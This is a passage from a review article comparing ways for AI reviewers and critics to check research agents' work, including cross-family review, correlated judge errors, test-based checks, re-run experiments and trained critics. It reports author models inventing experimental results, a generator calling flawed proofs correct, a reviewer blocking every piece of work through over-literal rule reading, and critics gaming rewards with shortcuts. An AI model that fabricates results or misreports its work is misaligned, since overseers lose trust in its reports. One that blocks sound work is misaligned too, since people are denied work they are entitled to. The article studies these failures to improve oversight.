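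Lu and colleagues suggest this happens because models favour solutions that resemble their own. They tested the idea with twelve models by measuring how similar each pair's written solutions were. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more of one model's wrong answers the other accepted when verifying them, even when the models came from different families.

However, the averages probably overstate what a builder would gain by switching families. A strong model has little left to improve when it checks its own work, while the average for checking other families includes weak solvers with many obvious errors. The study also counts a model before and after its final training as two families, so some cross-family pairs share a developer and much of their training.

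The gains from self-checking may also be small because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's answers. If the problem is that a reviewer is too easily persuaded by familiar reasoning, a different model should help. If the model that wrote the answer has already done all the checking it can with the same information, the same model might still help when it gets something new to examine, such as a log. The study can't separate these explanations, because the model families that checked themselves most were also the most accurate.

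Gains were also larger for mathematics, logical formulas and Sudoku than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it.

### When the stronger model reviews, and when the weaker one does

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice of reviewer on two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model drafted solutions to the same 116 medium and hard programming problems, all released after the models' training data ended, and then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which the experimenters ran against hidden tests.

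| Author | Reviewer | Problems passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
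| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so same-model review can help a lot. Claude's review of the same drafts added another 5.2 points, or six problems, a small enough difference that it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it could be because Claude is a different model or because it is a better one.

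The results for Claude's drafts show that having a different model review the code is not enough. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's ten failures, no more than Claude fixed when it reviewed its own code, and broke 13 programs that had worked. In one case it replaced a working method for finding a running median with a new design that failed the tests. The reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more here than its independence. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, who found that repair helped most when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code.

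The experiment covers only one pair of models, so it can't show how much of the asymmetry comes from their difference in ability. The instructions may also have made the damage worse, because the reviewer always had to return a whole program and so could rewrite one that already worked. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether a change is needed, but they did not test this.

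Some of GPT-5.5's gain may have had little to do with finding reasoning mistakes. In one fix that Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the solution. GPT-5.5 also spent an average of 39 seconds on a draft, compared with Claude's 86, so it may have left more for a second pass to find. A longer first attempt might have produced some of the same gain, but the experiment did not test this.

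No pairing of an author and a reviewer beat Claude working alone. Claude alone also cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 with Claude reviewing, and passed two more problems. A builder who can afford a stronger model should therefore first consider using it as the author.

These results only partly agree with those of Lu and colleagues. Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself, as we would expect from their account of reasoning models, but GPT-5.5 gained a lot. The tasks also differ. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects programs can't introduce errors into a working one, and a reviewer that repairs programs can help even when the model that wrote them would fail again on every retry.

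### How different other developers' models are

The case for using another developer's model as the reviewer depends on that model making different mistakes from the research agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Kohli notes that the study covered more than 350 models and found agreement of 60% on some benchmarks. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, which supports choosing another developer. But it was also higher between more accurate models, so the best available reviewers may be among the least independent.

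*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a broader measure of similarity, CAPA, which also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities models assign to each option. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Several studies of judges allow a more direct comparison, based on the correlation between two judges' errors. The studies used different tasks, so the figures are best compared within a row.

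| Study and judges | Same model | Same family or developer | Different families or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez, repeated runs | 0.50–0.93 | – | – |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli, nine judges | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small trained judges | 0.36–0.39 | – | 0.24 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The nine votes in Kohli's panel were worth about two independent ones. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The panel had only two same-family pairs, so its estimate of the family effect is rough. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.11.

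Kohli also tried keeping only the best judge from each family. The seven remaining votes were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, down from 2.18 for all nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

The frontier figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, higher than among three Gemini models. Two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, that means when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

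The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open models. On its own, this low correlation is not a good reason to choose a small open model as the reviewer, because a judge that guessed at random would have a correlation of zero with every other judge. The small models were right only 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

The reported averages imply that a frontier judge from another developer repeats about 48% of a frontier model's mistakes, while a small open model repeats about 43%. The small model catches only slightly more of the mistakes, and it is wrong about a third of the time overall. Builders should compare reviewers by the errors they catch and the correct work they reject, not by correlation alone.

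Weak judges can still be useful in a panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%. But on a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the panel of eleven did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

Some of the correlation between accurate judges may come from errors in the reference answers. Suppose two judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of items, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. On the items with wrong reference answers, both judges will usually be right and both be marked wrong, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the reference answers barely changed the result for their small judges. But those judges made many errors,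 so the test is less reassuring for models that are right 92% of the time.

The cause of the shared errors is unknown, but item difficulty does not seem to explain them. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the small models left the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged on the main dataset. In a small experiment, one kind of reinforcement learning did not make judges' errors more alike.

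All these judges chose labels or preferred responses rather than reviewing research papers, but their results still make it unsafe to assume that models from different developers make independent errors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports similar evidence from code review, where even the most accurate reviewer passed three quarters of other models' wrong programs.

### Research systems that review across families

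*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source research system that normally pairs a Claude model as author with a GPT model as reviewer, or the reverse. Users can also choose a reviewer from several other developers. The author model gives the reviewer file paths and a goal for the review, but no summary of the work. The reviewer then scores the work and lists what to fix. By default, the process ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 and the author model has resolved every critical problem, or after four rounds.

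ARIS adds three audits to this general review. The first checks the evaluation code for faults, such as reference answers that a model invented. The second rates whether the results support each claim fully, partly or not at all. In the third, a reviewer in a fresh context compares the paper's numbers with the raw result files. A same-model reviewer could carry out the same checks, so even if these audits catch many errors, that would not show how much the second model family contributes.

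Yang and colleagues say that their single overnight run, which raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5, is not evidence that cross-family review is better. During that run, the system also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims. They have planned a comparison on at least 12 paper drafts, with equal computing budgets for self-critique, a separate reviewer on the same model, and cross-model review in both directions. Three people would rate the results without knowing which system wrote each review. Testing both directions matters because, as the results for Claude and GPT-5.5 show, the better reviewer could otherwise be mistaken for the more independent one.

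*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) requires the reviewer's model to come from a different developer than the author's model. The system checks each new piece of research against a rulebook that a person wrote. Scripts check what they can first, and no model can overrule a failure they find. The reviewer sees the committed files but not the author's prompts or reasoning, and it can block work only by citing a rule. If the two models can't settle a problem within a set number of rounds (three by default), a person decides.

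Dong and Chen tested two reviewers on 30 generated pieces of work, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects. The Claude reviewer found 38 defects and blocked none of the ten clean pieces. The GPT-5.1 reviewer found 41 under the more lenient scoring, but it blocked all 30 pieces, so its verdicts didn't separate good work from bad. Many of its objections came from literally applying a rule that required a source for "each numeric entry". Some entries in the clean work had no source, but Claude and the people who wrote the rule had read it less strictly.

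This also doesn't test cross-family review, because a script wrote all the work and neither model reviewed anything from its own family. The two reviewers ran under different software and settings, and each ran only once. Still, the result shows that switching to another developer's model can change how strictly a reviewer interprets its instructions, so a builder who switches should expect to test and perhaps rewrite those instructions.

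CrossAudit also ran on a real computational-chemistry project, with a Claude author and an OpenAI reviewer. The reviewer raised 23 distinct problems over 21 reviews, and later reviews confirmed that the author had fixed 20 of them. No same-model reviewer examined the same work, so we can't know how many of the 23 problems one would have found.

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate research system with two reviewers and a separate agent that does the analysis. One reviewer runs on Claude Opus and the other on GPT, so that they would differ. Both receive the code, figures and summary statistics from the actual run. In one analysis of El Niño, a review led the agent to replace a measure that unfairly penalised climate models for getting the timing of natural variations wrong. The correction changed which climate models the agent selected for its projections.

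Even repeated runs of one model do not make exactly the same errors, so Pantiukhin and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that two reviewers on the same model have no independence. Their argument for mixing model families rests on earlier research, and their seven demonstrations do not isolate the effect of the choice of reviewer.

ARIS and CrossAudit therefore provide working designs for cross-family review, but neither they nor CMIP-Forge's demonstrations provide controlled evidence that it beats same-model review. That evidence has to come from studies of simpler tasks.

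### Testing candidates on the author's work

The most useful test is to give every candidate reviewer the same set of finished work from the research agent it would review, including both correct and wrong results. The candidates should include the agent's own model in a fresh context, a stronger model from the same family if there is one, and at least one strong model from another developer. If the reviewer will edit the work, the builder should count what it fixes and what it breaks separately, because the net total is the same for a reviewer that changes nothing and one that breaks as much as it fixes.

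A comparison of reviewer models would also benefit from two options without a reviewer: the research agent working alone, and the research agent using the reviewer's share of compute for a longer first attempt. Most of the gain from a second model may come from the extra compute.

Small tests detect only large differences between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers lead to different outcomes on 15% of tasks, and the pass rate is 5 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A builder would need about 470 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 or so tasks, it makes more sense to rule out reviewers that clearly do harm than to rank the good ones.

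If the research agent already runs on the strongest model available, a weaker model from another developer can still raise objections, but it should not have the authority to replace the agent's work. Confidentiality can rule out another developer's model, since using one usually means sending unpublished results and code to a second company. In that case, the only practical choice may be a stronger model from the same developer or the same model in a fresh context.

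## Making the verdict depend on tests and re-run experiments

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the research agent can still learn something the agent did not know by running a program or experiment, because neither of them decides the result. If a paper reports 91% accuracy and its code produces 84%, running the code shows the gap whatever the model believed beforehand. But the model still chooses what to run and how to interpret the output, and its misunderstandings can affect both choices.

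### One message from outside

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured how much a coding agent gains from a reliable outside verdict. Ten models worked through the 280 chains of 20 requests, starting a new conversation for each request and working on the code left from the previous one. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agent normally never learned the result. In a second condition, whenever those tests failed, the agent was told only that external verification had failed and had one round to repair the code before the next request.

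That message raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. However, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke also rose by 3 to 9 points, because each repair began in a new conversation where the model had to work out again what the code did. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help, so the benefit came from the verdict.

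The verdict came from the hidden tests, so a model reviewer sending the same message could hardly do better. It would miss some failures and reject some working code. The experimenters simulated these wrong rejections on 100 chains by sending the message after every real failure and after a random share of correct submissions. Each chain ran in a single conversation, so the completion rates are not comparable with the 51% and 59% above.

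| Messages sent | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| After every failure | 60% | 64% |
| After every failure and 10% of correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| After every failure and 50% of correct submissions | 47% | 53% |

An occasional false alarm does little harm, but the paper's strict GPT reviewers rejected about half of all correct programs. If one of these reviewers sent the messages, its false alarms alone would erase most of the gain, and the wrong programs it accepted would reduce the gain further.

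### Why naming the failed test helps

Naming the failing tests in a rejection helped more than repeating a bare rejection. When the original conversation continued, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failed requests after one bare rejection and 46% after one that named the failing tests. It needed between three and four rounds of bare rejections to reach 46%. The difference was larger when the repair began in a fresh conversation. In that setting, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of failures when the rejection named the tests and 16.8% when it didn't, and only 28.8% after four rounds of bare rejections.

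An agent told only that its work failed will recheck it using the same understanding of the request that led to the mistake, and may find nothing wrong. In one chain of requests on cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, GPT-5.6 had written three decorators (short markers that change how a function behaves), each of which could register a command by itself. The next request asked for the decorators to work together. GPT-5.6 rewrote them, passed all 41 visible application tests, and submitted. Two hidden tests from the earlier request now failed because two of the decorators no longer worked alone. If GPT-5.6 had been told only that its work failed, it would probably have rechecked how the decorators worked together, which was fine. The name of one failing test, `test_argument_decorator`, points to the part that broke.

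Claude also made bolder changes when it was told which test had failed. Its repairs then broke another test in 12% of rounds, compared with 7% after a bare rejection, so the whole test suite should run again after each repair. A reviewer of research can be just as specific by attaching the command it ran and the output that contradicts the paper, whereas a comment like "The results are unconvincing" leaves the author to guess what is wrong.

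### Tests that share the author's misreading

Most research code has no hidden tests, so the reviewer has to write its own. Passing the coding agents' own tests was almost useless for predicting whether a submission would pass the hidden tests. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

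A failed check is usually better evidence than a passed one. The command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* checked their first complete solution in more than 99% of cases. When a check failed, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it passed, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The averages imply that roughly 31% of first solutions were right, so a passed check was some evidence of correctness, but far too weak to justify approval.

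A test can repeat the mistake in the code it checks. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve short programming problems and kept the wrong solutions that ran without crashing. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the problem. The earlier tests may have missed the remaining faults because the model misread the problem when writing both the tests and the code, or because it didn't try the right inputs.

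Tests based on faulty code can pass on that code and fail once the bug is fixed. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when models were given a buggy program, only 3% of the tests they wrote failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one, while many more did the opposite.

A reviewer can avoid copying the code's mistakes by writing its tests from the research plan before it opens the code. In Sion and April's experiment with planted faults, a reviewer running on the builder's model wrote tests from the specification, and the system froze them before the reviewer read the program and added more. Together these tests caught 95% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for the builder's own tests. A reviewer from another provider following the same procedure also caught 85%, though it may just have been a weaker model. Writing tests first also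 led the same-model reviewer to ask about ambiguities in the specification, which can expose a misreading. However, the builder's programs were all correct, so the experiment could not test whether the reviewer would share a misreading that caused a real fault.

Tests written from a specification can also be wrong. When four models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* wrote test suites this way, the developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56% of the suites. In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7 to 2.3% of tests were actually mistaken, but a defect in the program that ran the tests made many valid ones fail, accounting for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. A builder should therefore run a reviewer's tests on code known to work, where there is any, and let the author dispute a failure by citing the plan.

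### Making the observation with both answers hidden

Some claims can't be turned into a program that passes or fails. Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck for such cases, after finding that small models usually accept their own wrong answers about medical images. The method takes an answer that the model has already accepted and tests it in three steps, each in a fresh context with the same model.

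In the first step, Contrast, the model answers the question again without seeing the original answer, to produce a rival answer. It then states an observation that would distinguish the two answers. In an invented example, the original answer places a shadow in the upper part of a lung and the rival places it in the lower part. The observation might be how far the shadow is from the top of the lung, stated without mentioning either answer.

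In the second step, Measure, a new session receives only the image and that question, and records its observation. It cannot favor either answer because it is not shown them. In the third step, Bind, another session receives the observation and the two answers in random order, and judges which answer the observation supports. The system keeps its approval only if the observation supports the original answer. The rival answer helps determine what to measure but does not itself count against the original.

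Jin and colleagues report that MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the strongest alternative, which was to describe the image before reading the answer. But their table of averages shows a larger fall of 19.4 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%. Either way, the improvement came without changing the model.

Part of the fall came from rejecting more answers of every kind, including correct ones. The averages imply that the false rejection rate rose from about 16% with ordinary checking to 38% with MirageCheck, but 1 − f − r still rose from 0.11 to 0.22. If 41% of the answers are correct, which is roughly the models' average, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from about 44% with ordinary checking to 52% with MirageCheck, so nearly half are still wrong.

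All three steps seem to matter. On a subset of one question set, the full method accepted 53% of wrong answers, and removing any one step raised that to between 69% and 72%. But the observation still comes from the same model, so the method cannot help when the model misses the relevant detail or lacks the knowledge to interpret it. On a set of expert-level questions, the verdicts remained close to chance.

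In research, a script can often make the observation, which removes that weakness. Suppose a paper attributes an improvement to a new method, but a rival explanation is that the new method trained for longer than the baseline. Comparing the number of training steps in each log would help distinguish the two explanations, and a script can extract both numbers without being given either explanation. This use goes beyond what Jin and colleagues tested.

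### Re-running the experiments

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a reviewer that runs the code behind a project. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. One agent repeats the experiments without access to the report, and a second compares the new results with the originals. Withholding the report makes it harder for the first agent to copy the published numbers instead of reproducing them.

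Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. The automated reviewer found 67 of them and 51 others. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code, even if it could read it. It also wrongly rejected more work in those cases. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one examined each project, so a second person might easily have spotted some of the 51 extra failures.

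One report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its account of how a model predicts several words in a row. All three replications produced 0.72 instead, and the reviewer found that the research agent had used only some of the examples. The higher correlation supported the report's claim more strongly, but the discrepancy showed that the evaluation was not the one the report described.

A re-run can reproduce every number in a paper without exposing its most serious faults. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reports five consecutive runs of a system in which GPT-6.1 chose its own questions about societal and environmental problems, did the research and wrote the papers. A reviewer running on Claude Opus 5.5 received a copy of each first draft with its plans, code and records. It re-ran each analysis with a single command that regenerated the numbers,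 tables and figures, and the reported numbers reproduced in all five cases.

The main faults were in interpretation. One paper tested whether adding numerical summaries of satellite images to terrain and surface-water data helps match wetlands with similar water conditions. In control tests the author had planned, shuffled summaries changed the results as much as the real ones did. Before seeing the results, the author had also written a rule for when to qualify its claim, but the abstract presented the improvement without applying that rule. Another paper's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. A third paper took both its correct answers and the labels meant to audit them from the same database.

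The reviewer made 40 findings across the five drafts. The author adopted 29 fully and 11 partly, and the wetland paper's final version says that an improvement due to the satellite summaries "was not established". The author's acceptance does not prove that every criticism was right, and nobody reviewed the final versions. The reviewer came from a different model family, so the study does not show that GPT-6.1 would have found the same faults in its own work.

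### What a successful re-run leaves open

Reproducing the numbers shows that they follow from the code and data, but not that the code measures the right thing. For example, re-running the Kimi Code program that generated fabricated measurements would produce more fabricated measurements.

How much a re-run can reveal also depends on where it starts. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), on a system for testing research claims, notes that replaying saved evidence checks only a recorded computation. A fresh run can reveal more. For example, fresh runs showed that the paper on MMD-FUSE, a statistical test, states a setting that its released code does not use. But even a fresh run of the author's code is not an independent implementation, as Fujimura acknowledges, so a wrong formula in the code will give the same wrong answer again.

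A reviewer that is good at catching execution failures may still be poor at judging what the results mean. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites work in which automated reviewers with access to logs caught nearly all planted execution failures but fewer mismatches between paper and code. In another study it cites, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Fujimura's reviewer did find such problems, perhaps because it had detailed plans to compare with the papers.

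A system should record these judgments separately. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) recommends assessing a result's reproducibility separately from whether its evidence needs clarification or repair. *FactReview* (2026) checks whether the output of a run supports or challenges each individual claim. With a single overall verdict, the wetland paper's perfect reproduction could easily have hidden the failure of its main claim.

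Some faults of interpretation are easier to check if the author has to commit to its controls, main measure and rule for success before any experiment runs. The wetland paper's overclaim was visible because the reviewer could compare the abstract with a rule set in advance, instead of relying on its own sense of what was convincing. But if the author and reviewer both misunderstand what the question requires, the plan can contain the same mistake, and the experiment may still pass every test they set.

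## Training a separate critic from the same starting model

A builder can also train two copies of one model, one as the author and one as the critic. Their weights then differ, but both keep much of the starting model's knowledge and many of its errors. The main question is whether the critic's training corrects the errors it would otherwise share with the author.

### Learning to find planted bugs

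*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. It started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as the versions of ChatGPT in the study. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques like the ones the programmers preferred.

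CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT did with only a prompt, and both caught more than human reviewers. ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT, according to a rough extrapolation. Both models reported imaginary or trivial bugs much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones.

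Because the bugs were planted, the programmers had a known fault to judge each critique against. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. But planted bugs, like other planted errors, may not resemble the starting model's own mistakes.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They trained the critic, a related DeepSeek model, to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted and expert scores, so predicting 0.5 for a proof the experts scored 0 earned 0.5.

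Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaws it lists do not exist. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons could earn nothing.

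The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed just as accurate. These quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings had also served as the reward, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than new expert scores would be.

Next, the team trained a proof generator, starting from the verifier's checkpoint. Early on, when the generator had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded it for assessing its own work accurately:

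reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × analysis quality

The verifier scores the proof, and its meta-verification scores the quality of the analysis. The table shows the generator's maximum reward, assuming it follows the required format.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
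| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof and none for denying it. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the generator can get the full reward for a wrong proof that it calls correct. Training therefore doesn't penalize a misunderstanding that the generator and verifier share.

As the generator improved, training the verifier required harder examples. For each new proof, the system produced many analyses and had the meta-verifier check any reported flaws. If enough checks confirmed the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the label was 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labelling.

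Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures. Repeated analyses can catch flaws that the verifier detects only some of the time, but a flaw it never detects gets the label "correct", and the next round trains the verifier to keep accepting it.

Experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. When it could not complete a proof, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt.

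These results show that a model can learn to criticise its own proofs usefully, but they do not show that the author and critic must be separate. From the second round on, each new verifier started from a checkpoint that could both write and check proofs, and a single model wrote and checked the final proofs. The study also did not compare how often the verifier missed errors in DeepSeek's proofs and in other models' proofs.

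### One model or two

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, compared a dedicated critic with a single model that both writes and critiques programs. The critic predicts what a program will print for a given input, without running it. The system compares these predictions with the expected outputs of known tests and submits the program with the most predicted passes.

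Some copies of each starting model were trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs, and others only to predict outputs. The table gives the share of outputs predicted correctly on two sets of competition problems.

| Starting model | Trained for | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | Both jobs | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| CWM | Prediction only | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both jobs | 68.4% | 76.5% |
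| Qwen2.5-7B | Prediction only | 74.6% | 80.1% |

The dedicated Qwen critic also chose better among programs written by another Qwen model with the same starting model than a single Qwen model did among its own. Maimon and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity to both write and judge programs well.

Only 15% of the combined models' training examples were prediction tasks, so the dedicated critics probably had much more practice at predicting outputs, which may explain part of the difference. Training for the task mattered more than separating the roles. On the first set, the released version of CWM scored 57.7%, training for both jobs added 22.5 points, and specialising added another 4.8.

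Without such training, using a model's predictions to repair its own programs made its results worse. On the first set of problems, the share solved in one attempt fell by 10.6 points for Qwen3-32B and by 4.8 points for the released version of CWM. After training for both jobs, CWM solved 63.2% of the problems with this repair method, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to write solutions.

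*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) reports that training a single model for images and text to judge answers also improved the answers it wrote. This gives builders who can't run two models a reason to try training one to do both jobs.

### Trained reviewers for research

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reviewer for whole papers and used its scores to train a model that writes papers. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, started from Mistral-Large-2 (123 billion parameters) and learned from human reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The team built three versions of the writing model, also called CycleResearcher, from Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Mistral-Large-2, so only the largest version shared the reviewer's starting model.

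Each author model wrote three papers from a list of references. The reviewer scored them, and training then made the author model more likely to write papers like the best one and less likely to write papers like the worst. The author models invented their experimental results to save time, so the reviewer could reward results for looking plausible but not for being true.

On real ICLR papers, CycleReviewer predicted the decision correctly 74% of the time, close to the 75% for individual human reviewers and well above GPT-4o's 53%. It gave papers by the three research agents average scores of 5.36, 5.38 and 5.15, in order of the agents' size. The agent trained from the same starting model as CycleReviewer scored lowest, so there is no sign that CycleReviewer favoured it. But this is weak evidence against favouritism, because the agents also differed in size and in how much text they could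 handle during training.

Three human experts then rated papers from the smallest author model, each the one CycleReviewer scored highest among 100 attempts. The papers averaged 4.8 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for papers from The AI Scientist and about 5.5 for ICLR submissions. CycleReviewer's average for papers selected this way was about 7.0, though some inflation is expected when the same reviewer is used to train the author model and select its papers. The smallest author model and CycleReviewer came from different starting models, so the human ratings do not show whether a shared starting model made the inflation worse.

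In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model to write research plans but did not train the grader, which was a frozen copy of the same model from before the training. Only the grader was given a list of requirements drawn from the published paper behind each research goal. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals.

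But on feasibility, they preferred the trained model's plans only 36% of the time. During training, the frozen copy had rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not part of the training, rated them as less so. The grader's weakness had affected how the trained model wrote its plans. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing an inherited gap, but Claude was also a stronger model, so the gap may reflect the grader's ability more than the starting model it shared with the trained model.

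Newer work trains critics on the results of real experiments. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen-3.5 critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its score, leave it the same or lower it. The training used about 26,500 changes whose effects were known from running the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote example critiques for part of that data, so the critics also learned from another developer's model.

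| Critic | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 41.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained | 60.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, untrained | 36.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, trained | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 46.6% |

The critics had to compare the old and new programs on a fixed list of criteria before giving a verdict. Without that requirement, reinforcement learning lowered the 9B critic's accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, as its analyses became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

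Each trained critic then helped train an author from the same starting model. The critic judged every proposal 16 times. If at least 13 verdicts agreed, the majority decided the author's reward; otherwise, the system ran the experiment. Only 36% of proposals needed an experiment, so the same number of experiments allowed 2.75 times as many training steps. The 9B author averaged 25.2 on later tasks, compared with 19.6 for an author trained only on real experiments.

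On a separate test set, the rule sent about 70% of the critic's mistakes to a real run. It missed the other 30% because the critic's verdicts on them largely agreed, so a builder should also run a random sample of the cases where the verdicts largely agree.

A critic of research ideas can also be improved without training. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used untrained models to choose which candidate solutions a research agent should run. This raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the models run small pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. A builder without thousands of labelled examples could start with this approach.

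### Whether training removes inherited gaps

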